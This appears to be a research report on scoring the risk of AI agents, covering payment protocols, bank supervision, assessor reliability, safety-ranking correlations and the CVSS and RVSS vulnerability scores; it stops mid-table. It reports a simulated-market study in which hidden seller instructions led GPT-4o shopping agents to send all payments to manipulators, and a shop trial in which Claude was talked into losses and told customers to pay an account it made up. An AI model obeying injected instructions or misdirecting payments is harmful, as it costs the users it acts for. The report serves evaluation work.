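Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. Users sign the exact basket and price if they are present for the purchase, or sign instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price, if they want the agent to buy later. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched the same month, can use payment tokens that work only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps sellers distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated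 visitors.

These controls mainly concern authority. A payment token limited to one seller and $150 would stop the agent from sending $5,000 to a fraudster, and a signed basket would help settle a dispute over who ordered 500 chairs. But a mandate cannot show that a purchase was wise. If a user authorises "running shoes under $150" and a misleading page persuades the agent to buy a poor pair for $149, the payment is still authorised.

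Protocols also differ in how easily a buyer can get money back. Buyers can usually dispute card payments. Coinbase's x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for web services in digital currency, and a buyer generally cannot reverse a completed blockchain transfer without the recipient's help. An assessor should score card and x402 payments separately, even if the agent, the spending limit and the user's instructions are the same.

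### Fraud and manipulation by sellers

People who want an agent's money can try to influence its decisions. In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested this in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, using up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents asked for goods and services, compared offers and paid. Models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality.

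The researchers also had some sellers use fake credentials, false social proof and hidden instructions. When sellers used hidden instructions, customer agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Developers have since replaced both models, so the result is weak evidence about which company's agents are safer now. It still suggests that two agents with the same spending limit and tools can carry very different risks, even though a rubric that scores only permissions would rate them the same.

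Ordinary product pages can affect agents' choices without any fraud. In another 2025 experiment, researchers built a mock shopping site and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. A product's position affected how often agents chose it, and the best position differed between models. Agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour those that the site endorsed. Small changes to a product's description could also give its seller a much larger share of sales.

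An assessor could run a similar test on a purchasing agent by showing it the same products in different orders, with and without misleading text, and counting how often its choice changes for no good reason. The test should include fake suppliers and invoices, because an agent that resists a flattering product description may still accept a false change of bank details.

A trial with real money revealed simpler weaknesses. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that cost about $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop lost money. The trial involved one shop, an older model and customers who enjoyed testing it, so the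 result can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. A spending limit would have prevented few of these mistakes, since most involved selling too cheaply or failing to collect money. An assessor therefore needs to check what an agent can give away as well as what it can spend.

### Many agents acting alike

Limits on individual agents can also fail to prevent large losses that many agents cause together. Suppose 1,000 companies use purchasing agents built on the same model, each with a daily limit of $10,000. If one fraudulent page deceives them all, they could lose $10 million in a day without any agent exceeding its limit, and no company's own score would show the problem. The shopping experiment gives some reason for concern because agents' choices tended to concentrate on a few products.

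Many trading agents that react to the same news by selling the same shares could also move prices, even if each trades a modest amount. Their combined effect could be comparable to that of Knight's router, which moved prices on its own.

*Recursive Governance* deals with one form of shared failure. Its system maps which agents use one another's output and, when an agent fails a test, blocks every agent that depends on it directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, a failure in the trade execution agent blocked six others and left ten running. This result follows directly from the blocking rule, so the simulation doesn't show how much money the method would save. The map would also omit the link between two purchasing agents that share a model but never exchange information, unless the institution recorded the shared model as a dependency. Another useful criterion would be the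 share of a company's payments, or of a market's trades, that relies on one model.

### What bank supervisors use

SR 26-2, the current guidance for American banks on managing model risk, does not cover AI agents that make payments or trades. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's text of the guidance states that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance". The cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), states that the guidance should be most relevant to institutions with over $30 billion in assets.

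The guidance also leaves out software that follows fixed rules without any underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, so it probably would not have covered Knight's router either. It does cover a conventional statistical model that only estimates a customer's chance of default. This scope makes some sense for guidance about faulty estimates, but the guidance is therefore a poor basis for deciding how closely to oversee software that can move money.

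Under the same footnote, banks must still use their existing risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise reads the exclusion as leaving these tools under the expectations that apply to banks in general. SR 26-2's advice to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods could also be useful by analogy, because many agents acting alike pose a similar problem.

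When the guidance came out in April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no new rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, 2026). By June, regulators had begun to raise the subject in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

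OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for bank examiners on 4 November, using "super intelligence" for what was previously called artificial intelligence. OCC suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has also published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

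The OCC framework applies to credit decisions, customer service and fraud detection as well as payments, so it is closer to a uniform framework than to one tailored to transaction agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and the scope of permissions among the factors for classifying a system. The framework treats the volume of activity separately, as a reason for closer human involvement, and includes detection under resilience. An examiner could therefore ask about every part of the loss calculation. However, the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and a bank could consider each factor without calculating how much its agent might lose in 20 minutes.

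## What makes scores comparable across kinds of agent

For an agent that recommends doses to doctors, a good guide to risk is the share of its wrong doses that doctors accept. For a robot, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour, and for a payment agent, it is the money the agent could lose. Nobody can rank the three agents by comparing these figures, because one is a percentage, one is a rate and one is a sum of money.

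Fair scoring can mean that every agent answers the same questions, or that the same score represents the same expected harm. A scoring system can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Suppose a company has 100 robots and 100 purchasing agents in its medium tier, all scored using the same questions. If the robots cause $1 million of harm a year and the purchasing agents $100,000, the company has treated every agent alike, but "medium" means ten times as much harm for a robot. Separate questions for each kind of agent could in principle make "medium" represent the same expected harm for both.

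A company deciding where to send its reviewers needs equal scores to represent equal harm across different kinds of agent. That is much harder to establish than whether two forms contain the same questions, which anyone can check. However, developers may find a shared form easier to accept.

### When one question measures different things

Exam designers have a name for part of this problem. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same true ability tend to get the same score on it, whichever group they belong to. A maths question about cricket scores lacks it, because pupils who have never watched cricket will do worse than equally good mathematicians who have. For agents, the condition is that the score depends on the agent's true level of the property and not on its kind:

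P(score | true level, kind) = P(score | true level)

A risk rubric can fail this condition when it scores reversibility. ARC's anchors run from "Fully reversible" (1) to "Irreversible or cascading" (3). For every kind of agent, as with the dosing tool, assessors must choose whether to score the reversibility of the output or of the harm.

| Kind | Scoring the output | Scoring the harm | ARC's example score |
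|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1: the tool can withdraw a suggestion | 3: nobody can undo a fatal overdose | 1 |
| Movement | 1: the robot can drive back the way it came | 3: nobody can undo a crushed foot | 3 |
| Payment | 1: the agent can cancel an order before it ships | 3: a fraudster may keep the money | 1 |

Liu and colleagues' scores for advice and payments fit the agents' output, while those for movement fit the resulting harm. The gap between 1 and 3 may therefore reflect whether the assessor scored output or harm more than it reflects differences between the agents.

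A better anchor might be the share of the worst plausible harm that anyone could undo within a day. All three assessors would then be looking at harm, and for payments they could use the bank's recovery rate. Injuries would still be hard to score, since a broken arm that heals in two months is neither reversed nor permanent.

Some failures of invariance matter only for comparisons between kinds of agent. If the anchors make every payment agent score one point too low, payment agents are still ranked correctly against each other, but a payment agent that scores 2 is riskier than a robot that scores 2. A tailored framework can tolerate this error because it never compares payment agents with robots.

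Exam designers can test for invariance because an exam has many questions about one ability. They compare pupils from different groups who have the same total score and check whether both groups do equally well on the suspect question. This method doesn't transfer easily to ARC, whose twelve dimensions measure twelve different things, so two agents with the same total need not have equally reversible actions. An assessor would need an outside measure of reversibility, such as the share of real losses that companies recovered. No rubric for agents seems to have had such a test.

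### How far assessors agree

Scores for different kinds of agent aren't comparable if assessors disagree about how to score a single agent. The most detailed evidence comes from software security. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four software flaws each. One of the eight CVSS metrics, scope, records whether a flaw in one component can affect others outside its security boundary. For each of the five flaws on which the study examined scope, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other. The agreement coefficient was below 0.1 each time, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is full agreement.

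Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documentation helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted to adjusting the answers until the total looked right.

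Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts already found troublesome, so scorers probably agree more on an average vulnerability. Still, CVSS rates only software vulnerabilities and has a long specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples. A newer rubric that covers chatbots, robots and payment agents is unlikely to produce more consistent scores without similar guidance.

Studies of the EU AI Act suggest that giving people help with classification may not be enough to make their ratings comparable. Hanif et al. (2024) asked 16 people who work on AI to sort eight systems into the four risk classes of a draft of the Act. Each person classified four systems unaided and the other four with a decision tree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.67 are too low even for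 tentative conclusions.

| Systems | Alpha without the tree | Alpha with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious (the draft mentions them) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Not obvious | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The tree seemed to help with easy cases and hurt with hard ones, but there were so few participants that both changes could be noise. One system that was supposed to be easy to classify recognised patients' emotions. Nearly half the participants using the tree called it limited risk because it would help patients, while the rest called it high risk because it could violate fundamental rights, and a more precise question would not settle that disagreement.

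The final version of the Act has caused similar trouble. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 67 employees of a large industrial company used an online questionnaire to classify their own AI systems. Each person classified a different system, so the study could not measure agreement, but 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. An earlier round with 11 employees identified the term "safety component" as a problem, because the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently. A robot engineer and a software engineer could therefore interpret the same question differently without noticing, which is a failure of invariance caused by the assessor's background.

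Some disagreement between assessors is easy to correct. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each excerpt of technical documentation complied with the EU AI Act. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.65. Two of the six experts in the study had strong leanings in opposite directions, and leaving them out raised alpha to 0.79. A company could find such leanings by having all its assessors score a few of the same agents, and then adjust the scores to account for them.

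Adjustment works less well when experts disagree about what an AI system should do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's mental health answers. The reliability of a single expert's rating was below 0.40 on every factor, which counts as poor, and only 0.09 on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes answers, and their disagreements were consistent because they held different views of AI's role in this field. Averaging their ratings would give a more stable score, but it might be one that none of them would defend.

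For agents, the closest thing to a test of scoring reliability is in *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026). *AgentStripes* gives a released version of an agent 0 to 7 stripes for how well its developers have engineered it to be reliable and safe. Language models scored 30 public agents using only code and documentation. When the models were given the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence they were given changed.

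The 27 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone would produce many matches. In the main results, 17 agents had one stripe, one had two, and 12 had no level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. Two random sets of results in those proportions would match about 48% of the time. If the 22 agents had a similar mix, their 11 matches are about what chance would produce. An assessor may therefore need to standardise the evidence as carefully as the questions.

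*AgentStripes* also measures engineering quality more than risk, and agreement between language models doesn't guarantee agreement between people. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) had a panel of people score platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, but the organisers didn't keep individual scores, so they could not calculate agreement. No study seems to have had several people score the same advisory, physical and payment agents with one risk rubric.

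### Scope, measurement and weight

Corporate sustainability ratings can help explain why two assessors of AI agents disagree, because rating agencies also reduce many unlike properties to one score. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies and traced their disagreement to differences in scope (which properties a rater includes), measurement (how the rater assesses each property) and weight (how much each property counts).

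An invented example shows how to separate them. Two assessors rate the same purchasing agent out of 10:

| Property | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | 8 (weight 50%) | 4 (weight 60%) |
| Reversibility | 6 (weight 50%) | 6 (weight 20%) |
| Privacy | Not included | 2 (weight 20%) |
| Result | 7.0 | 4.0 |

If A adopted B's rating of 4 for possible loss, A's result would fall to 5.0, so the difference in measurement accounts for 2.0 of the 3.0 points between them. If A then counted possible loss three times as heavily as reversibility, as B does, its result would fall to 4.5. Adding privacy at B's weight would lower it to 4.0. The differences in weight and scope therefore account for 0.5 points each, although taking the steps in a different order could change the shares.

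Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the divergence across the six agencies to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. If agent scores diverged in the same proportions, a rule that fixed the dimensions and weights for everybody would leave more than half of the disagreement in place. For example, two assessors could both include human oversight, while one checks that the company has an approval policy and the other counts the wrong orders that approvers let through.

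The percentages for sustainability ratings may not apply to AI agents. Sustainability agencies use very different data from one another, and a rubric with well-measured anchors would reduce that source of disagreement. The aggregation rule also probably matters more for agents, since ARC effectively takes the highest score while CBRA multiplies scores.

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced its ratings on specific categories. Similarly, an assessor who trusts a vendor might give its agent lower risk scores on every dimension. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very similar scores on unrelated dimensions as a warning sign of this effect.

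### RiskRubric's several evaluators

Using several assessors can limit the influence of any one of them. The Cloud Security Alliance launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to rate AI models from 0 to 100 and from A to F, using one automated testing engine. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version in which several organisations run their own engines, called scanners, under a common method. The first three are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each scanner must give stable scores when it retests the same system, and the organisation running it must keep the raw results for audit and disclose when it is scoring its own products.

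The new version covers models, agents and MCP servers, which are programs that give a model access to tools and data. It drops the old category for a vendor's reputation and adds one for excessive agency, which measures whether a system stays within its permitted scope. Security has a weight of 20% and the other five categories 16% each, with some adjustment for the type of service. The scores reflect impact, likelihood and how often test attacks succeed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026).

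Each score also has a confidence index based on how many different scanners contributed to it. Catteddu doesn't mention agreement between the scanners as part of the index. If only the number of scanners counts, scores of 30, 60 and 90 would give the same confidence as scores of 59, 60 and 61. Scanners that follow the same method may also miss the same problems, in which case a third scanner adds less information than it appears to.

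RiskRubric would not yet make a robot's risk score comparable with a payment agent's. It sorts systems by layer of technology, such as model or agent, so a warehouse robot's controller and a purchasing agent would presumably both count as agents. Tuning the weights by type may make each score more accurate, but somebody would still have to show that a B for a model means the same risk as a B for an agent.

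Catteddu said the new platform would launch in the third quarter of 2026. In June, Tumeryk released a beta version of its own score for the framework, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (2026). As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no announcement that the full platform has launched.

### Whether safety rankings carry over

Comparing agents would be easier if a model that is safe in one setting were also safe in others. A company could then test each model once and use the result for its chatbots, robots and payment agents. Researchers can check whether safety carries over by ranking the same models on two different tests and calculating a rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

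*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, one of the tests it used, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether it was unsafe. The correlation below uses the share of harmless records that the model correctly cleared. InjecAgent measures whether a model with tools resists instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model carries out.

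| Rankings compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and harmful requests in chat | 19 | +0.72 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 18 | −0.24 |
| Recognising a household hazard and refusing to act on it | 6 | −0.26 |
| Payment safety and any of the other tests | None found | None found |

The +0.72 is adjusted for the models' general knowledge, and its 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. It is the best evidence that safety carries over from chat to tool use, but both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The −0.24 is calculated from Wang and colleagues' published scores, and with 18 models it is indistinguishable from zero. The hazard figure comes from the six models in the earlier table of results for Chang and colleagues' simulated household.

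Six models are far too few for a firm conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation disappeared when they tested 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

A single test can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's attacks and correctly cleared just 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. A weak model can look safe on AgentHarm because it fails at the task, as Qwen did in the household test. R-Judge's main metric has a different flaw, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

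Other studies compare how safely models behave in chat and with tools, but don't report a correlation between the rankings. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. The gap reached 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models acting as agents passed about 46% and 23% of safety tests on average. The best results for particular types of risk were around 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversations. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

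No study seems to have ranked the same models in chat, software tool use, robotics and payments. Until one does, a company has little reason to choose the model for its purchasing agent based on a chatbot ranking. A uniform framework can require every agent to pass a safety test, but the test should involve the kind of action the agent will take.

### Why incident records are slow to help

Real incidents would be the most direct evidence that a score means the same thing for different kinds of agent. If robots and purchasing agents in the medium tier caused about the same harm over several years, the tier would be comparable for both. But serious incidents are rare, which makes this comparison difficult.

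Suppose a company records one incident among 100 robots and four among 100 purchasing agents. The purchasing agents' rate is four times as high, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37. This means that if the two kinds were equally risky, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The 95% intervals for the true rates are about 0.03% to 5.4% for the robots and 1.1% to 9.9% for the purchasing agents.

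To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 4%, the company would need about 425 agents of each kind. If incidents were ten times rarer, it would need about 4,300 of each. Waiting longer also adds evidence, but developers may replace the agents before enough accumulates.

Oversight further complicates the comparison because agents in a high tier have stronger controls, so they may cause no more harm than agents in a low tier even if the scores are right. A careless analyst could conclude that the scores are useless and remove the controls. Counting near misses and planting errors to see how often people catch them would provide more data, but somebody would have to show that these measures predict real harm equally well for each kind of agent.

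### Borrowing data from other kinds

A company with little data on one kind of agent could use that kind's own incident rate, which may rest on one or two events, or the rate for all its agents together, which ignores any difference between kinds. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives more weight to the kind's own record as the record grows. In a simple version:

Estimated rate = (incidents in this kind + *k* × overall rate) ÷ (agents of this kind + *k*)

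The number *k* sets how much weight the overall rate gets in each estimate. When *k* is 100, the overall rate counts as much as a record of 100 agents. The examples keep the overall rate at 2.5%, or five incidents among the 200 agents above.

| Kind | Incidents | Agents | Own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.75% |
| Purchasing agents | 4 | 100 | 4.0% | 3.25% |
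| A new kind | 1 | 10 | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| Purchasing agents, larger record | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% | 3.9% |

One early incident no longer makes the new kind look four times as dangerous as the average, and the estimate for purchasing agents hardly changes because their record is larger. Statisticians usually estimate *k* from how much the kinds differ. If their true rates are far apart, *k* should be small, because the other kinds' rates are then a poor guide to any one kind's rate. With only three kinds, there is little data for estimating *k*.

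The method also assumes that the kinds of agent are similar enough for evidence about one to be useful in assessing another. That is doubtful if an "incident" means a crushed foot for robots and a duplicate order for purchasing agents. Pooling makes more sense for narrower events that mean nearly the same thing for every kind, such as an agent ignoring a stop command or failing to record an action. A layered framework could pool evidence on these common criteria and assess stopping distances and spending limits using only each kind's own data.

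### Linking tailored scores

A company could also score each kind of agent on its own scale and then convert between the scales. The simplest conversion uses ranks. The company gives its strictest oversight to the riskiest 10% of its robots, the riskiest 10% of its purchasing agents, and so on. This needs no common unit, and it is reasonable if each kind has its own team of reviewers. But ranks don't measure how much risk there is. The riskiest 10% of agents that order stationery would get the same oversight as the riskiest 10% of surgical robots, and an unchanged robot could drop out of the top group because the company bought some riskier ones.

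Expected loss in money provides a common unit. Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once in 200 years of operation, and the company values such an injury at $500,000. The expected loss is $2,500 a year. A purchasing agent whose mistakes cost an average of $2 an order would have the same expected loss if it placed 1,250 orders a year. If the company valued the injury at $5 million instead, the robot's expected loss would be $25,000 a year. The result therefore depends on a moral judgement that the figure doesn't show, as it does when someone chooses weights for a score. An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster, and it ignores who suffers. The company can choose to risk its own money, but a worker near the robot may have had no say. The method suits insurance and comparisons between payment agents better than decisions about safety.

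Shared reference cases make the judgement behind a comparison easier to see. Experts read descriptions of real or invented agents of several kinds and decide which ones pose about equal risk. Suppose they match a robot that scores 30 on the robot scale with a payment agent that scores 20 on the payment scale, and a robot that scores 70 with a payment agent that scores 60. A payment score of 40 would then correspond to a robot score of about 50, if risk rises evenly with score between the reference cases on both scales. Rubric scores often only rank agents, so it may be safer to use the cases to set tier boundaries than to convert every score.

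Experts may disagree about the reference cases, as they did about the system that recognised patients' emotions. Few people also know enough about both braking systems and payment fraud to compare them well. A panel could include specialists in each field, publish how widely their judgements varied, and assign an agent to the stricter tier when they were split. The cases would also help ordinary assessors. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, definitions and examples were the help people opened most often. Reference cases seem the most practical of the three methods for setting tiers, but they would still need checking against incident records as these grow.

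## What happened when one security score was applied to robots and medical devices

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the starting point for OWASP's AIVSS, dates from 2005. Security teams apply it to flaws in mail servers, cars and infusion pumps. Its designers had ordinary computers in mind, and people who applied it to machines that can injure someone found some scores looked too low. To fix this, they tried a separate score for robots, special guidance for scoring medical devices, and new safety fields in CVSS itself.

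### How CVSS turns answers into a number

Version 3.0, from 2015, has eight metrics. Four describe how easy an attack is: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a user has to do something first. Each answer has a number, and the formula multiplies them:

Exploitability = 8.22 × closeness × complexity × access rights × user action

Three more metrics describe the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), or roughly whether an attacker can read data, change it, or stop the system from working. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one:

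Loss = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

Impact = 6.42 × loss

The score is exploitability plus impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the eighth metric, scope, shows that the flaw can affect other components, a slightly different formula applies and usually gives a higher score.

### A flaw that could crash a car

*Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) discusses a small device that plugs into a car and passes on commands from the driver's phone. Its default password was "password". An attacker within Wi-Fi range could steal data, take the car or make it crash.

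The attacker must be nearby, but the attack is otherwise easy, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84. The losses of confidentiality and integrity are low and the loss of availability is high, so the combined loss is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.44 = 0.73 and the impact is 4.70. Exploitability and impact add up to a score of 7.6, rounded up, or the score is 8.8 if the assessor decides that the scope has changed. Both scores are in the high band, below critical. A flaw in an office computer with the same eight answers would score the same.

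Mayoral Vilches and colleagues conclude that CVSS fails to capture the danger. The formula has no term for injury, but the problem also lies partly in the inputs. Someone who can send a car false commands has arguably caused a high loss of integrity. With integrity loss rated as high and scope as changed, the original formula gives 9.6, which is critical.

### A separate score for robots

The proposed remedy, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), alters the CVSS formula in several ways. It adds a safety metric worth 0.15 if an attack could harm the robot's surroundings and 0.35 if it could harm people. The formula adds 1.2 times this value to the loss, so when the scope is unchanged, danger to people adds 2.7 points and danger to the surroundings adds 1.2 points.

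RVSS also gives more weight to attacks that require physical access. CVSS weights them at 0.2, on the assumption that computers sit in guarded rooms. RVSS uses 0.4 for a robot in a hospital or warehouse and 0.62 for one in a public place such as an airport. Another new metric raises the exploitability score by up to half for old flaws, because robot makers often leave them unrepaired. Under RVSS, assessors rate flaws in shared software libraries by their worst plausible use, whereas CVSS 3.0 could give them 0 because a library does nothing by itself.

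Mayoral Vilches and colleagues compared the two systems on four flaws:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Toy and educational robots obey commands from anyone | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| A telepresence robot runs an attacker's commands | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| An attacker can take over industrial arms and disable their safety mechanisms | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Shared robot software fails to shut down properly | 0.0 | 5.9 |

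The toys' lower overall score is sensible, since they can hardly hurt anyone, but the score fell because RVSS takes into account that an attacker would usually need physical access to the robot. The safety metric itself raised their score from 6.6 to 7.7, on the cautious assumption that they could damage their surroundings.

The second and third rows are a bigger problem. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say that the telepresence robot moves slowly and poses little danger, yet it gets the maximum score, the same as an industrial arm with its safety mechanisms disabled, whereas CVSS scored the arm higher. The score of 5.9 in the last row depends on the assumption that an attacker could control the robot through a bug that leaves a program running.

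The new formula also contains errors. The paper gives three different multipliers (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) for a flaw between one and three years old. More seriously, when the scope has changed, CVSS subtracts 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵ from the impact. In CVSS this is always less than one point, because the loss cannot exceed 0.915. The safety metric raises the industrial arm's loss to 1.33, which increases the subtraction to about 197 points. The published formula therefore gives the arm an impact of about −187, so its score of 10 must come from some other calculation. Both errors are easy to fix, but errors are less likely to be noticed in a formula that few people use.

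RVSS was meant to become the de facto standard for robots, according to its launch post, *Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS)*, but it never gained many users. In a forum thread, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, Mayoral Vilches defended a separate robot database that used the new score, partly because CVSS doesn't account for how robots interact with people. A developer in the same thread saw no good reason to "strike out on our own" when existing databases already had reusable tools and procedures.

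The developer had a point, because much of the security world depends on those databases. According to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), government mandates and the payment card industry's security rules rely on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which uses CVSS. A robot maker that adopted RVSS would probably still need a CVSS score for its customers.

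Even Alias Robotics, the company behind RVSS, used CVSS in public. Its researchers found a flaw in an industrial robot's computer, and GCVE's record of it, *CVE-2020-10278*, gives the severity in CVSS even though the record came from the company's own robot database. The public code for calculating RVSS scores last changed in March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Researchers still cite the idea, as *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) does in a discussion of industrial security, but that doesn't mean anyone uses the score.

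### Medical questions for the same formula

In 2019, researchers at the security company CyberMDX found a flaw in some of GE Healthcare's anaesthesia machines. The flaw scored only 5.3, a medium rating, although GE acknowledged a direct risk to patients. CyberMDX's Elad Luz said in SecurityWeek's *FDA Approves Use of New Tool for Medical Device Vulnerability Scoring* that an attacker could alter only a few functions remotely, but that those might be the worst ones to alter on an anaesthesia machine.

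MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had been working on this problem under contract to FDA. It kept the CVSS 3.0 formula and wrote questions to help assessors choose the inputs. Under the *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), the assessor considers six types of data and functions, including diagnosis, treatment, clinical workflow and passwords. For each, the assessor decides whether an attacker could read it, change it or block access to it, and how serious that would be. The most serious answer about changes, for example, becomes the integrity rating. An unknown answer counts as the worst case.

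The loss of integrity is rated high if an attacker could change a dose or significantly delay treatment. This could substantially raise the score of a flaw like the one in the anaesthesia machines. The formula gives 5.3 for an easy remote attack that causes only a low loss of integrity. If the assessor rates the loss as high instead, the score rises to 7.5, which is in the high band.

Assessors also record their answers in an "extended vector", a code that accompanies the score. Some answers, such as whether a privacy breach could involve 500 or more patients, don't affect the score. Others carry a warning that the flaw might endanger patients and that the manufacturer may need a separate safety analysis. A hospital can therefore see why a flaw scored 7.5 and which answers didn't affect the score.

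FDA announced on 20 October 2020 that it had qualified the method, according to Chase and Coley's web page on the rubric. The evidence came from pilots with four manufacturers, in which teams scored seven real flaws and seven invented ones. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* lists six real flaws that the manufacturers had already scored and then scored again with MITRE's questions:

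| Original score | Score with the questions | Change of band |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 2.4 | Medium to low |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | None |
| 9.9 | 10.0 | None |
| 8.8 | 7.6 | None |
| 5.3 | 8.0 | Medium to high |
| 7.6 | 6.8 | High to medium |

Half of the flaws changed severity band, but that is only three out of six. None of the invented flaws in the first pilot changed band. Two real flaws moved down because the questions made the teams think differently about scope. One moved up because the team had originally considered only the effects an outside researcher had reported, and the questions led it to consider others.

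The participants thought the new ratings were more accurate. They knew their devices well, but they were judging their own companies' products, and FDA's summary includes no independent measure of harm to patients. There is also little evidence on consistency. Pairs of teams scored three flaws separately and agreed on the band each time, with one input different. By comparison, NVD and a US government team for industrial systems chose identical inputs for only about 37% of medical flaws. But the paired teams worked for the same manufacturer and knew the same product, which probably explains some of their agreement.

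The FDA called the data "thin" and limited its approval of the scores to flaws in devices already on the market. It discouraged manufacturers from using the scores in applications to sell new devices. Some had used them there to show little more than that a safeguard was better than nothing.

### Human safety in the common score

Version 2 of CVSS, released in 2007, included an optional metric for collateral damage that covered "loss of life" as well as lost property and revenue. Version 3.0 removed the metric, and some members of MITRE's working group regretted its removal. According to the trade magazine MPO, version 4.0 restored it under a new name.

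The organisation that maintains CVSS released the new version on 1 November 2023, in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). It replaces scope with separate ratings for a flaw's effects on the vulnerable system and on other systems, and the second group can include effects on human safety. There are also two specific places to record possible injuries:

| Who fills it in | What they record | Effect on the score |
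|---|---|---|
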